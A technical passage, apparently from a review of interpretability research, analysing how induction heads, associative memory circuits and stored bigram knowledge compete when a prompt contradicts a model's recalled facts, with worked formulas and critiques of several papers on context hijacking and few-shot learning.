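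The four matrices don't make this comparison, so the trained model must have learned something more. Late in training, $W_O^{(2)}$ and $W_F$ moved slightly away from the pairs in the formulas. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer had begun to use the head's output as well as the current token. Wang and Sato instead keep the stored pairs fixed and calculate which logit is largest.

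### How realistic the assumptions are

Bietti and colleagues restored some of what the simplified model leaves out. They trained all the parameters, including the embeddings, replaced the linear feed-forward layer with an ordinary one, and added the usual normalisation. The model learned much the same pairs, so the main result doesn't depend on frozen embeddings or a linear layer, at least on this task.

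Having one head per layer matters more for anyone trying to find the circuit. When Bietti and colleagues used four heads per layer, one head in the first layer did most of the attending to the previous token, but several heads in the second layer shared the copying, so no single matrix contained the whole list of pairs. Each head in a large model also has a small internal dimension $m$, which limits its matrices. Nichani and colleagues proved that such a matrix can still store a number of pairs roughly proportional to $md$. For a head in Llama-2-7b, $md$ is 128 × 4,096, or about 520,000, so this limit alone doesn't rule out storing a pair for every token in the vocabulary.

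The task also causes only mild interference between characters in the memory, because the main experiments used 128 dimensions for 65 characters. A real model may have ten times as many tokens as dimensions. The capacity theorems cover that situation, but only for random vectors. In a trained model, related words can have similar embeddings, so a cue for one word may partly retrieve what belongs to another. This interference doesn't average out like random noise, and could change an answer systematically.

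A linear memory has one limitation that no number of dimensions can remove. Given the sum of two cues, it returns the sum of what each would retrieve alone:

$$W(u_1+u_2)=Wu_1+Wu_2$$

An outer-product memory is linear, so it can't learn a separate response to a combination of two cues. Bietti and colleagues point out that this requires a nonlinear layer, which can learn to respond only when both cues are present. Words made of several tokens need such a layer, because the meaning of "windowpane" isn't the sum of the meanings of "window", "p" and "ane". This fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that a feed-forward layer combines the pieces. Once a single vector represents the whole word, an outer-product memory could store pairs for that word as it does for tokens. Concept heads might work this way, but Bietti and colleagues' experiments can't test this because their texts consist of single characters.

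## When the prompt beats stored knowledge in a two-layer model

The induction head's contribution is usually too small to override a strongly stored bigram if the matrices are used as Bietti and colleagues wrote them. Wang and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Hijack Mechanism in In-context Learning through Associative Memory*, derived a formula for how large that contribution has to be.

They later renamed the paper *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*. The first title alludes to context hijacking, the effect Jiang and colleagues had described. Wang and Sato used "knowledge hijacking" more broadly, for two failures that are outcomes of the same comparison in their formula. A prompt can displace a fact the model has stored, or the model can ignore the prompt and answer from its weights.

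### The associative memory transformer

Wang and Sato call their model an associative memory transformer. It has two layers, and for the theory they set its weights by hand instead of training them. It is the four-matrix copying circuit with one change: the first key matrix pairs the vector for "one token back", $r_{-1}$, with the embedding of every token that can be a trigger. (The rest of this section assumes that any token can be one.)

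In a second version of the model, which they call "stronger", three numbers scale the stored pairs:

$$W_K^{(1)}=\tau_1\sum_k e_k\,r_{-1}^\top,\qquad W_K^{(2)}=\tau_2\sum_k e_k\,(Pe_k)^\top,\qquad W_O^{(2)}=\tau_3\sum_k o_k\,\big(W_V^{(2)}e_k\big)^\top$$

The first two, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, determine how sharply the two heads focus their attention. The third, $\tau_3$, determines how much the induction head adds to the logits. The feed-forward matrix $W_F$ is unchanged and holds $\log\pi(v\mid q)$, the log-probability that $v$ follows $q$ in training.

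Wang and Sato give pairs that never occur in training a small probability $\epsilon$ instead of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so with a probability of zero, no prompt could make the model predict these pairs.

### How the context enters the logit

Suppose the model has learned that "Japan" usually follows "Tokyo", and the prompt is "Cairo Egypt, Tokyo Peru, Tokyo". Each word and each comma is one token, so "Peru" is at position 5 and the last "Tokyo" at position 7. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are large, the prediction takes four steps.

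1. In the first layer, every position after the first gives practically all its attention to the position before it. "Peru" receives the tag "preceded by Tokyo".
2. In the second layer, the last "Tokyo" compares itself with these tags. Every position that follows an earlier "Tokyo" scores $\tau_2$, and the others score about 0. If there are $n$ matching positions, each gets $1/n$ of the attention. Here $n$ is 1.
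3. The head copies the token at each matching position with strength $\tau_3/n$. If $v$ stands at $f(v)$ of these positions, its logit rises by $\tau_3 f(v)/n$.
4. The feed-forward layer adds $\log\pi(v\mid\text{Tokyo})$ to the logit of every token $v$.

The logit of $v$ after a final token $q$ is therefore

$$z_v\approx\log\pi(v\mid q)+\tau_3\,c(v),\qquad c(v)=\frac{f(v)}{\sum_u f(u)}$$

where $c(v)$ is the share of $q$'s earlier successors that were $v$. If "Peru" followed "Tokyo" three times and "Kenya" followed it once, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

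The share is defined only if $q$ has occurred before. If it hasn't, all positions score about the same in step 2, and the head spreads its attention over the whole prompt. This happens with the Eiffel Tower prompt, because its final "of" doesn't appear earlier. So although Jiang and colleagues' hijacking experiments inspired the analysis, the formula doesn't cover their best-known example. It describes a simpler conflict, in which the current token was followed earlier in the prompt by a token that didn't follow it in training.

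### The condition for override

The softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Since $e^{\log\pi}=\pi$, the result is

$$P(v)=\frac{\pi(v\mid q)\,e^{\tau_3 c(v)}}{\sum_u \pi(u\mid q)\,e^{\tau_3 c(u)}}$$

The model multiplies each token's stored probability by a factor between 1 and $e^{\tau_3}$ that depends on the token's share of the context. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

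Let $u$ be the token that stored knowledge favours. For $v$ to become more probable than $u$, the difference between their shares has to make up for the difference in stored probability:

$$\tau_3\,\big[c(v)-c(u)\big]>\log\frac{\pi(u\mid q)}{\pi(v\mid q)}$$

To be the model's answer, $v$ must also beat any other successors in the prompt.

Suppose "Japan" has a stored probability of 0.9 after "Tokyo" and "Peru" has 0.001. The ratio is 900, and its logarithm is 6.8. If "Peru" is the only successor of "Tokyo" in the prompt, its share is 1 and it wins when $\tau_3$ is above 6.8:

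| $\tau_3$ | Probability of "Japan" | Probability of "Peru" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 78% | 13% |
| 6.8 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 23% | 75% |

At $\tau_3=5$ the prompt makes "Peru" about 130 times as probable as before, but the model's top answer is still "Japan". A test that records only the top answer would miss this effect.

Override is harder when the prompt also contains other successors of "Tokyo". Take $\tau_3=8$ again, with "Peru" following "Tokyo" three times out of four. If the fourth successor is "Kenya", "Peru" gains 6, which is not enough for override. If the fourth is "Japan", the advantage of "Peru" shrinks to 4, because "Japan" also gains 2.

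Repetition alone has no effect in this formula. "Peru" gets a share of 1 whether "Tokyo Peru" appears once or eighty times. Real models can behave differently. For example, LLaMA-7B changed its answer about the Eiffel Tower only after eight copies of the misleading sentence.

Imperfect attention is one possible reason. Let $\tau_1$ be large but $\tau_2$ only moderate. In a prompt of $T$ tokens, the $n$ matching positions then receive this fraction of the attention between them:

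$$\frac{n\,e^{\tau_2}}{n\,e^{\tau_2}+T-n}$$

With 40 tokens and $\tau_2=3$, one match gets 34% of the attention and eight matches get 83%. If $\tau_3$ is 10, a single "Tokyo Peru" adds 3.4 to the logit of "Peru", too little to close the gap of 6.8, while eight copies add 8.3, which is enough. Repetition helps here because it draws attention away from irrelevant tokens.

The full formula also has an exception for prompts that begin with $q$. The first token has nothing before it, so the previous-token head can attend only to the token itself. The head therefore tags the first "Tokyo" as "preceded by Tokyo", and the circuit treats "Tokyo" as one of its own successors. In the prompt "Tokyo Peru, Tokyo", this reduces the share of "Peru" from 1 to 1/2. At $\tau_3=8$, "Peru" gains only 4, and the model predicts "Japan". Putting "Cairo Egypt" in front of the prompt would change the answer to "Peru".

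### When weak attention makes position matter

In the strong version, a pair's position in the prompt makes no difference. Wang and Sato also analyzed the original version, in which all three strengths are set to 1, and found that position does matter.

Suppose "Tokyo" has two successors in the prompt, "Peru" at position $t_1$ and "Kenya" at a later position $t_2$, and each appears once. At any position $t$, the first-layer head scores the previous token 1 and the others 0, so the previous token gets $e/(t+e-1)$ of the attention, where $e \approx 2.718$. At position 10 this is only 23%. The other positions get $1/(t+e-1)$ each, so every tag is a mixture of all the tokens so far.

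When the last "Tokyo" compares itself with these tags, the two successors score

$$s_1=\frac{e}{t_1+e-1},\qquad s_2=\frac{1+e}{t_2+e-1}$$

The denominator grows with position, so a later tag contains less of the token just before it. But the numerator has an extra 1 because the tag at "Kenya" contains "Tokyo" twice, once from the position just before and once, more faintly, from the earlier pair.

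If both successors have the same stored probability, "Kenya" wins when $s_2$ is larger than $s_1$, which means

$$t_2<t_1\Big(1+\frac1e\Big)+1-\frac1e$$

With "Peru" at position 10, the limit is 14.3. At position 12, "Kenya" wins with a score of 0.271, against 0.232 for "Peru". At position 15 it loses because its score has dropped to 0.222. So the model favours the more recent successor only if the two successors are fairly close together.

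The effect on the prediction is tiny, because the head divides its attention among all the positions in the prompt and these small differences in score hardly change the division. If the prompt has 20 tokens and "Kenya" is at position 12, the head adds about 0.060 to the logit of "Kenya" and 0.058 to that of "Peru", which makes "Kenya" 0.2% more probable than "Peru". Position can therefore change which successor is most probable only when the successors' stored probabilities are almost identical. Pairs that never occurred in training meet this condition, because Wang and Sato give them all the same probability $\epsilon$.

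### Suppression depends on the baseline

Wang and Sato conclude that stored knowledge in their model "never promotes the occurrence of tokens but only suppresses inappropriate occurrence". They reason that a probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive.

This does not follow, because predictions depend only on the differences between logits. The main experiment uses a vocabulary of 233 tokens. Adding $\log 233$ to every stored term leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the term for "Japan" becomes +5.3 and the term for "Peru" becomes −1.5, still 6.8 apart. After this shift, stored knowledge promotes every token whose probability is above $1/233$ and suppresses the rest.

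Removing the feed-forward matrix also shows that stored knowledge promotes "Japan" in any ordinary sense of the word. Without the matrix, and with nothing to copy from the prompt, the model would give each of the 233 tokens a probability of about 0.4%. Adding the matrix raises the probability of "Japan" to 90%.

The same mistake can make the context look weaker than it is. The outcome depends on how far a token starts behind its strongest competitor. Wang and Sato say that a token with a stored probability of 0.1 starts at −2.3, and that a head of strength 1 is unlikely to overcome this. But if the other leading candidates also have a probability of 0.1, they start at −2.3 too, and even a small contribution from the head decides the answer.

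However, for pairs that never occurred in training, which are the most interesting case of in-context knowledge, the difficulty of override depends on $\epsilon$, a number that the researchers choose. If "Japan" has a probability of 0.9, a new successor needs a boost of 6.8 when $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and 13.7 when it is one in a million. The proof in the paper's appendix instead leaves these pairs out of the matrix. Their stored term is then 0, which is higher than $\log 0.9$, so the model, taken literally, would rank successors that never occurred in training above the most frequent ones.

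### Unusual successors

The formula also predicts that it is always harder for a rare successor in the prompt to override stored knowledge than for a common one, because the head adds the same amount to both. A good statistician would give the rare one more weight, since it is better evidence that the prompt follows its own rule.

Bietti and colleagues' artificial texts show how large the difference can be. When a character occurs for the second time, the table compares the correct probability that the same successor follows, under the earlier assumption of one trigger in twenty characters, with the formula's answer for $\tau_3=8$:

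| How often this successor follows in ordinary text | Correct probability | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 89% | 23% |

The formula gives the context almost full weight when the repetition is probably a coincidence, and less weight when the repetition is probably a rule. No choice of $\tau_3$ fixes both rows, since a larger value improves the second and makes the first worse. Bietti and colleagues' trained model tended toward the correct pattern, perhaps because its feed-forward layer had learned to use the head's output, which Wang and Sato's fixed matrix cannot do.

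The formula can also give the wrong relative probabilities when the prompt contains several successors. Suppose "Peru" and "Kenya" have equal stored probabilities and shares of 0.75 and 0.25. If the prompt reflects the true frequencies, "Peru" should be about three times as probable as "Kenya". With $\tau_3=8$, the formula makes it $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable. To get a ratio of three to one, the logits would have to contain the logarithm of each share, and a linear output matrix can't take logarithms.

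A trained network can get around this. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced a circuit that calculates the same shares, the fraction of the current state's earlier occurrences that were followed by each other state. The second feed-forward layer takes these shares as input and turns them into logits. Because this layer is nonlinear, it could approximate the logarithm. The trained model therefore supports the first part of Wang and Sato's derivation, in which attention computes a share. The second part, in which the share enters the logit directly, is more likely to be a product of their simplifications.

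Even the share may be too simple for heads that match more than one token. In D'Angelo and colleagues' induction circuit, partial matches also count, and an earlier "Tokyo" would count for more if the word before it also matched. The share would then be weighted.

### One capital with two countries

Wang and Sato tested the theory on a model trained on lists of capitals and countries, such as "Tokyo Japan, Cairo Egypt", up to 256 tokens long. The pairs came from the Google Analogy Dataset, a standard collection of word analogies. They contain 232 different words, which together with the comma make a vocabulary of 233 tokens.

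Wang and Sato made the stored knowledge uncertain by giving every capital ten false partners. Each false partner appeared between 1% and 10% as often as the true one, so the true country had a probability of about 50% to 91%. In every text, they also picked five capitals as triggers and gave each a random successor that stayed the same throughout that text. The two-million-parameter model therefore had to learn the usual pairs and also detect exceptions.

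They then gave the trained model prompts with conflicting evidence. A prompt repeated one capital with a first wrong partner, then with a second wrong partner, and ended with the capital alone:

$$A\,B_1,\ \ldots,\ A\,B_1,\ A\,B_2,\ \ldots,\ A\,B_2,\ A$$

Neither pair was part of the stored knowledge. Wang and Sato generated 1,000 prompts, varied the number of copies of each pair, and recorded how often the model answered $B_1$, $B_2$ or something from stored knowledge. According to the formula, these are the only possible answers, because every token other than $B_1$ and $B_2$ has only its stored term, so the one with the highest stored term always outscores the rest.

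The model chose $B_1$ more often as the number of $B_1$ copies increased, and its preference switched from $B_2$ to $B_1$ when the two were about equally frequent. This fits the strong-attention formula, in which only the shares of $B_1$ and $B_2$ matter. All the $B_2$ pairs came later in the prompt, so if the model had strongly favoured recent pairs, the switch would have required more copies of $B_1$.

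But if $B_2$ loses a copy whenever $B_1$ gains one, the experiment can't show whether the share of copies or their absolute number matters. Prompts with a single wrong partner, repeated once in some and eighty times in others, would distinguish the two.

Stored answers became more common in two situations. One was a tie between $B_1$ and $B_2$, which the formula explains well. Let the true country be "Japan", with a stored probability of 0.9, and let "Peru" and "Kenya" be the wrong partners, with 0.001 each. Either one needs a boost of more than 6.8. With $\tau_3=8$, the outcome depends on the shares as follows:

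| Share of "Peru" | Boost for "Peru" | Boost for "Kenya" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 7.2 | Kenya |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | Japan |
| 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 | Peru |

When the two wrong answers tie, they split the head's contribution, and neither gets enough to beat the stored answer whenever the gap in stored knowledge lies between $\tau_3/2$ and $\tau_3$. This result supports the theory more specifically than the general trend does, since almost any account of copying would predict that more copies have more influence.

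Stored answers also became more common in the opposite of a tie, when nearly all the pairs were $B_1$ or nearly all were $B_2$. This is surprising because a wrong partner that appears in nearly all the pairs gets almost the full boost. If "Peru" and "Kenya" have the same stored probability, the formula makes "Japan" least likely to win at these extremes.

In an appendix, Wang and Sato explain the rise by assuming that the two wrong partners differ in stored probability. Suppose "Peru" is so improbable that even the full $\tau_3$ can't raise it above "Japan", while "Kenya" is probable enough to exceed "Japan" when its share is high. As copies of "Peru" replace copies of "Kenya", the boost for "Kenya" shrinks until "Japan" becomes the most probable answer. "Japan" remains the answer up to the end because "Peru" never exceeds it.

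This could happen, but the change would come in the wrong place. If $\tau_3=5$ and "Kenya" has a stored probability of 0.05, with "Peru" still at 0.001, then "Kenya" needs a boost of 2.9 to beat "Japan" and loses once the share of "Peru" exceeds 42%. Stored answers would therefore increase from the middle of the range, rather than only when "Peru" is nearly alone.

For the change to be delayed until "Peru" has 90% of the pairs, "Kenya" would have to win with a share of 10%. Even the most frequent false partners in the training texts were only a tenth as common as the true country, a gap of 2.3 in log probability. A tenth of $\tau_3$ would have to exceed that gap, so $\tau_3$ would have to be above 23. And for "Peru" to lose even with the full boost, the stored probability of "Japan" would have to be more than ten billion times as high. The explanation also conflicts with the experiment's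 design, since both wrong partners were supposed to be absent from stored knowledge, and the theory gives all such pairs the same $\epsilon$.

The test prompts are also very unlike the training texts. A text of 256 tokens holds about 85 pairs, and if half of the 232 words are capitals, a given capital appears less than once per text on average. The test prompts repeat one capital dozens of times, which may push the trained model away from the formula. But the prompts that produce a tie also repeat a capital this often, and the formula works there. Measuring the stored logit and the copying strength for each word in the trained model would show whether the formula fails at the extremes or whether the words differ in a way that doesn't show up in the averages.

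## When related words change a recalled fact without being copied

Wang and Sato treat override as competition between a copying head and a store of bigrams. Jiang and colleagues, who described context hijacking, explain override without copying. In their account, the words of a prompt act as cues, and the model answers with whatever the cues jointly retrieve from its weights. In "The capital of France is", for example, "capital" and "France" each match part of what the model associates with "Paris", and together they retrieve it. An added sentence brings new cues, which can retrieve a different answer from the same memory without an induction circuit, even if that answer doesn't appear in the prompt.

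### Hijacking on CounterFact

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on CounterFact, the dataset that also supplied the concepts for the dual-route experiments. Each of its 21,919 items has a prompt, a true answer and a false one, such as "Eiffel Tower can be found in" with "Paris" and "Guam". The researchers added up to five copies of a sentence before each prompt and tested GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B and two versions of Google's Gemma, one of them trained to follow instructions.

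Their measure, the efficacy score, is the share of the $N$ items for which the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one:

$$\text{ES}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[P_i(\text{false})>P_i(\text{true})\big]$$

An item counts if the model assigns a probability of 3% to "Guam" and 2% to "Paris", even if its top answer is a third word. The score also includes items the model got wrong without an added sentence, so the effect of the sentences is the change from that baseline.

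| Text in front of the prompt | Example | Efficacy score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction that names the false answer | "Do not think of Guam." | rises |
| Statement that denies the false answer | "Hank Aaron does not play basketball." | rises |
| Instruction that names the true answer | "Do not think of Paris." | falls |
| Statement that gives the true answer | "Hank Aaron plays baseball." | falls |
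| Instruction that names a country, where the false answer is its language | "Do not think of France." (for "French") | rises |
| The same, where the true answer is its language | "Do not think of France." (for "French") | falls |

The first sentence raised the score, and further copies raised it more. The denials had this effect for all four relations tested (twin cities, native languages, sports and locations). Jiang and colleagues describe the denials as true, but their template can produce false ones. In the native-language version, a person "cannot speak" the false answer, but a native speaker of French may well speak English. This doesn't weaken the result much, because even a false denial is a reason to avoid the answer it names.

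In reverse hijacking, naming the true answer makes the models more accurate. As expected, "Hank Aaron plays baseball" helps. It is more informative that "Do not think of Paris" also helps, since a model that followed the instruction would become *less* likely to answer "Paris".

Token copying could explain the first four rows of the table, because the answer that becomes more likely is always in the prompt, but it can't explain the last two, where the prompt contains "France" and the answer is "French". Jiang and colleagues conclude that hijacking is more than token copying.

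That conclusion is sound, but it does not rule out other kinds of copying. Ren and colleagues found heads that attend to one word and promote a related one, such as "writing" for "pen". Such a head could attend to "France" and promote "French", and the hijacking experiments included no ablation that would reveal this. Related words were also tested on only one relation, in which each cue has an obvious partner. A harder test would use several weak cues, such as "Lake Michigan" and "deep-dish pizza" for Chicago, because neither is likely to produce the answer alone.

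Jiang and colleagues point to an example in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, though they didn't test commercial models themselves. The prompt describes a rock singer and guitarist who is the son of an actor, and the model has to give the surname that follows "Elvis". The answer is Perkins, but GPT-4 gave Presley, whose father wasn't an actor. The model can't have copied "Presley", because the prompt doesn't contain it. The cues about music seem to have outweighed the one detail that ruled Presley out.

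### A memory with several cues for each answer

To study this kind of recall, Jiang and colleagues invented a task called latent concept association. Each of the $2^m$ tokens is a string of $m$ bits, and each bit stands for a hidden feature, such as "is a capital" or "is French". Two tokens are related if they differ in few bits. The model receives a context of tokens related to some answer $y$ and has to output $y$.

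The probability that a token $t$ appears in the context falls with the number of bits $D(t,y)$ in which it differs from the answer:

$$\pi(t\mid y)\propto e^{-D(t,y)/\beta}\qquad (t\neq y)$$

$\beta$ controls how quickly a token's probability of appearing in the context falls as it differs from the answer in more bits. With three bits and $\beta=1$, about 71% of the context tokens differ from the answer in one bit, 26% in two and 3% in all three. The answer itself never appears. In a noisier version of the task, a share $1-\omega$ of the tokens are chosen completely at random.

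A very simple transformer can do this. It has one layer with one head and no feed-forward layer. The query and key matrices are zero, so the head attends equally to every position and its attention does nothing but average. The value matrix holds the memory:

$$W_V=\sum_t e_t\Big(\sum_{t'\in N(t)}e_{t'}\Big)^{\top}$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, which also serves as its output vector, and $N(t)$ contains the tokens that differ from $t$ in exactly one bit. This is an outer-product memory like the ones in Bietti and colleagues' circuit, except that every output has several cues. If the embeddings have length 1 and are orthogonal, the logit of $t$ is

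$$z_t=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t'\in N(t)}n(t')$$

where $n(t')$ is how often $t'$ occurs in a context of $T$ tokens. Each context token in effect casts one vote for each of its neighbours.

Take three-bit tokens and the context 001, 010, 100. All three are neighbours of 000, which wins with 3 votes. Now add 001, 010, 111 and 111:

| Possible answer | Its neighbours | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|---|
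| 000 | 001, 010, 100 | 3 | 5 |
| 011 | 001, 010, 111 | 2 | 6 |
| 101 | 001, 100, 111 | 2 | 5 |
| 110 | 010, 100, 111 | 2 | 5 |

The other four tokens get no votes in either case. The answer changes from 000 to 011, although 011 appears nowhere in the context. Two of the added tokens, 001 and 010, are cues for both the old answer and the new one, so a cue can help displace an answer it also supports. After division by the seven tokens, the logits differ by 1/7, so 011 is only about 15% more probable than 000.

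Here, the question and the added text go through the same memory, whereas Wang and Sato's model has one component for stored knowledge and another for the prompt. Jiang and colleagues mixed contexts for two different answers, and as they raised the share that came from the false one, the trained model gave the false answer more often. But the context in this task is evidence about the answer, so a good model should change its response. By contrast, the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" is no evidence that the tower is in Chicago. The task therefore shows how a memory could respond to cues, but it doesn't explain why a language model responds to irrelevant ones.

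### The theorem and the trained matrices

Jiang and colleagues proved that the simple transformer solves the task. For any error rate above zero, the model stays within it if the context is long enough. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Tokens have at least three bits.
- The context contains no random tokens, and any token except the answer can appear in it.
- The embeddings are orthogonal and have length 1, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.

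The length that guarantees a given error rate is much longer than necessary. For three bits, $\beta=1$ and an error rate of 5%, it is more than 93,000 tokens, but calculating the error directly shows that 30 are enough.

A related lemma gives an error rate of zero if every context token is an immediate neighbour of the answer. This can't hold for all contexts. If the context contains only copies of 001, then 000, 011 and 101 are equally good answers, so no model could reliably pick the right one.

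Trained models resembled the construction used in the proof, at least when they were small and trained only on this task. Jiang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on tokens of five to eight bits, with half of the context drawn at random, and then replaced the trained value matrix with the constructed one. Accuracy fell much less than in a control, where the new matrix gave each output randomly chosen cues. The strongest directions of the trained matrix were also closer to those of the constructed matrix than to those of the control.

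### Copying can look like recall

In this construction, a token in the context counts as evidence for its neighbours but not for itself, so adding 011 does not make 011 a more likely answer. In the version without random tokens, 011 cannot be the answer if it appears in the context. GPT-2 does the opposite, answering "Chicago" when the context mentions "Chicago". The construction therefore fits the "France" result better than the Eiffel Tower example that inspired it.

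Copying could account for both if related words have similar vectors. For example, each token's vector could list its bits, with −1 in place of 0, and the head could average these vectors and pass the result on unchanged. The best-matching output would then be the token that agrees with the majority on every bit. For 001, 010 and 100, the majority has a 0 in each place, so the answer is 000. After the four additions, three of the seven tokens have a 1 in the first place, four in the second and four in the third. The answer is now 011, as with the constructed value matrix, but here a mention of 011 also supports 011.

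Trained embeddings can take this form. Jiang and colleagues fixed the value matrix to the identity, so that the head passes vectors on unchanged, and trained the rest of the model. The dot product of two embeddings then fell almost linearly as the number of differing bits increased, as it does for the vectors that list the bits. They found a similar pattern with a trained value matrix when the embeddings had fewer dimensions than there were tokens, as in real language models. Accuracy was lower with the identity matrix, especially in short contexts, so training the value matrix did help.

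The associations can be stored in the value matrix or in the embeddings. If they are in the embeddings, a head that copies "France" also promotes "French", because the two words have similar vectors. Hijacking by related words could therefore come from either this kind of copying or recall through a value matrix.

### Word order and negation

The one-layer model doesn't represent word order. With uniform attention, shuffling a sentence doesn't change any word's contribution to the output, and "not" is just another cue that can't cancel the others. Jiang and colleagues justify this with their hijacking results, in which the meaning of the added sentences seemed to matter little. They didn't test shuffled sentences, which would have checked this directly.

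When only tokens with the same first bit as the answer were informative, the trained models learned to attend mainly to those tokens instead of attending uniformly. Attention can therefore filter cues by topic. But a denial of an answer is usually on the same topic as the question, so this filter wouldn't remove it.

Real models aren't completely insensitive to negation. Jiang and colleagues added the sentence "However, the Chicago river is in Chicago" to change the instruction-trained Gemma's answer. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine later open models. Most were more likely to produce a forbidden word right after the instruction not to mention it than after a long stretch of other text, but GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect.

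### Repetition and depth

In the voting model, repeating a sentence can change the result. Let the question be 001, 010, 100 and the added sentence 001, 010, 111. The question alone gives 3 votes to 000 and 2 to 011. Each copy of the sentence adds 2 votes for 000 and 3 for 011, so one copy produces a tie at 5 and a second makes 011 win by 8 to 7. This could explain why LLaMA needed several copies of the Chicago sentence, as could imperfect attention in Wang and Sato's model.

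In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how many copies of a sentence it took to change the answers of GPT-2 models of different sizes. All the models at first completed "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". The 12-layer model switched to "basketball" after two copies of "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball", the 24-layer model after eight and the 36-layer model after eleven. Deeper models also took more copies on average across four kinds of question. These averages leave out questions whose answer never changed. The deeper models are also wider, so depth may not be the cause.

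Li and colleagues explain hijacking by a different mechanism, in which each layer carries out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The model starts with a guess stored in training and adjusts it to fit those examples. A hijacking sentence acts as an example that closely resembles the question but has a different answer. They derive an error rate of the form

$$c_1-c_2\Big(1-\frac{kN}{\ell}\Big)^{\ell}$$

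where $N$ is the number of misleading examples, $\ell$ is the number of layers, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $k$ don't depend on either. The error falls with depth, as in the experiments, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the first few layers. Going from 12 layers to 36 typically raises the number of examples needed for a given error rate by only a few per cent. That is far too little to explain an increase from two copies to eleven.

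### Prompt examples as cues

Zhao (2023), in *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory*, applies the idea of cues to few-shot learning. On this view, solved examples in a prompt help the model retrieve something it has already learned rather than teach it a task, much as a hint can help a person remember a name.

The mathematics comes from Hopfield networks and, apart from a further linear step, is the attention formula. The query is a vector $u$ for the question, and the keys are vectors $z_1,\dots,z_M$ for the examples. Each example gets a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma\,u\cdot z_i}$, where $\gamma$ controls how sharply retrieval favours the best match. Zhao bounds the retrieval error by the sum of two terms. One is the distance between the best example's vector and the right answer. The other measures interference from the remaining examples and grows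 with

$$\frac{M}{t}\,e^{-\gamma\delta}$$

where $t$ is the number of copies of the best example and $\delta$ is its lead over the next-best match.

In the voting model, attention is uniform and every cue counts equally, so ten weak cues can outweigh one good one. In Zhao's model, a single example that closely matches the question can outweigh many poor ones, and adding more examples can make the answer worse. Neither model accounts for the order of cues or examples.

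The retrieved vectors come from the prompt, as in other comparisons between attention and Hopfield networks, even though the title refers to a large memory. Only experiments can therefore show whether the examples help the model recall stored knowledge.

Zhao tested GPT-3.5-turbo on two sets of medical exam questions:

| Examples in the prompt | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 41.6% |
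| Five chosen at random | 60.0% | 54.6% |
| Five similar in meaning to the question | 60.3% | 56.1% |
| Five that helped most on training questions | 62.5% | 59.9% |

Zhao thinks the large gain from examples shows that the model had stored the answers but couldn't reach them without a cue. The other rows make this doubtful. If examples worked by evoking particular medical facts, examples about similar subjects should have helped much more than random ones, but they helped only slightly more. The most successful method used the same five examples for every test question, chosen by how much each had helped on a sample of training questions. Five fixed examples can't be cues for hundreds of separate facts. They more likely show the model what kind of answer to give, which is the sort of information function vector heads carry.

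Some evidence supports the prediction that extra examples can do harm. For each question, Zhao picked the example that gave the best result on its own. Performance was highest with that example alone and dropped as soon as others were added. But choosing an example by its score on the same question inflates that score, so performance could drop even if the added examples didn't interfere.

Burns, Fukai and Earls (2024), in *Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning*, use the same mathematics for retrieval from the prompt alone. Their prompts contain pairs of an object and a label, and end with an object whose label is missing. The model treats the last pair as a damaged pattern, finds the earlier pair that resembles it most and fills in that pair's label. To do this, it compares positions by the vector

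$$\frac{2x_{i-1}+x_i}{3}$$

which mixes each token $x_i$ with the one before it and so does the job of a previous-token head. With vectors of at least 50 dimensions, the model was almost always right, even though each object looked slightly different every time it appeared. It can return only a label that is already in the prompt, however. It is an induction circuit described as a Hopfield memory, and without related vectors for related words it has no way of getting from "France" to "French".

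## Does few-shot learning depend on token copying?

Many few-shot tasks are abstractive, meaning that their answers don't appear in the prompt. For example, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should continue with "Cairo". In an extractive task, the model can find the answer in the prompt. Given "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", it should repeat the first of the three words, "pen".

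The three accounts predict different results if a researcher removes a model's token induction heads:

| Account | Extractive tasks | Abstractive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account, broad version | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| Dual-route model | accuracy falls for nonsense, less for real words | accuracy survives |
| Associative memory | accuracy falls if an induction circuit does the copying | accuracy survives if the examples still act as cues for the stored answer |

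The broad version is that induction heads carry out most in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues proposed this for learning as measured by loss, and later papers extended it to few-shot learning. The narrow version only describes a circuit and predicts nothing about Cairo. The associative-memory theories make the loosest prediction because they don't specify which heads deliver the cue.

### Induction heads against function vector heads

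*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, which carry information about the task. It covers seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7b, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Every head gets two scores. The induction score measures prefix matching on 50 random tokens repeated once. The function vector score measures how much the probability of the right answer rises in Todd's test with shuffled answers.

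Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores. Seven of the 12 models had none, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on function vector score. Ablating "induction heads" can therefore also damage the model's representation of the task.

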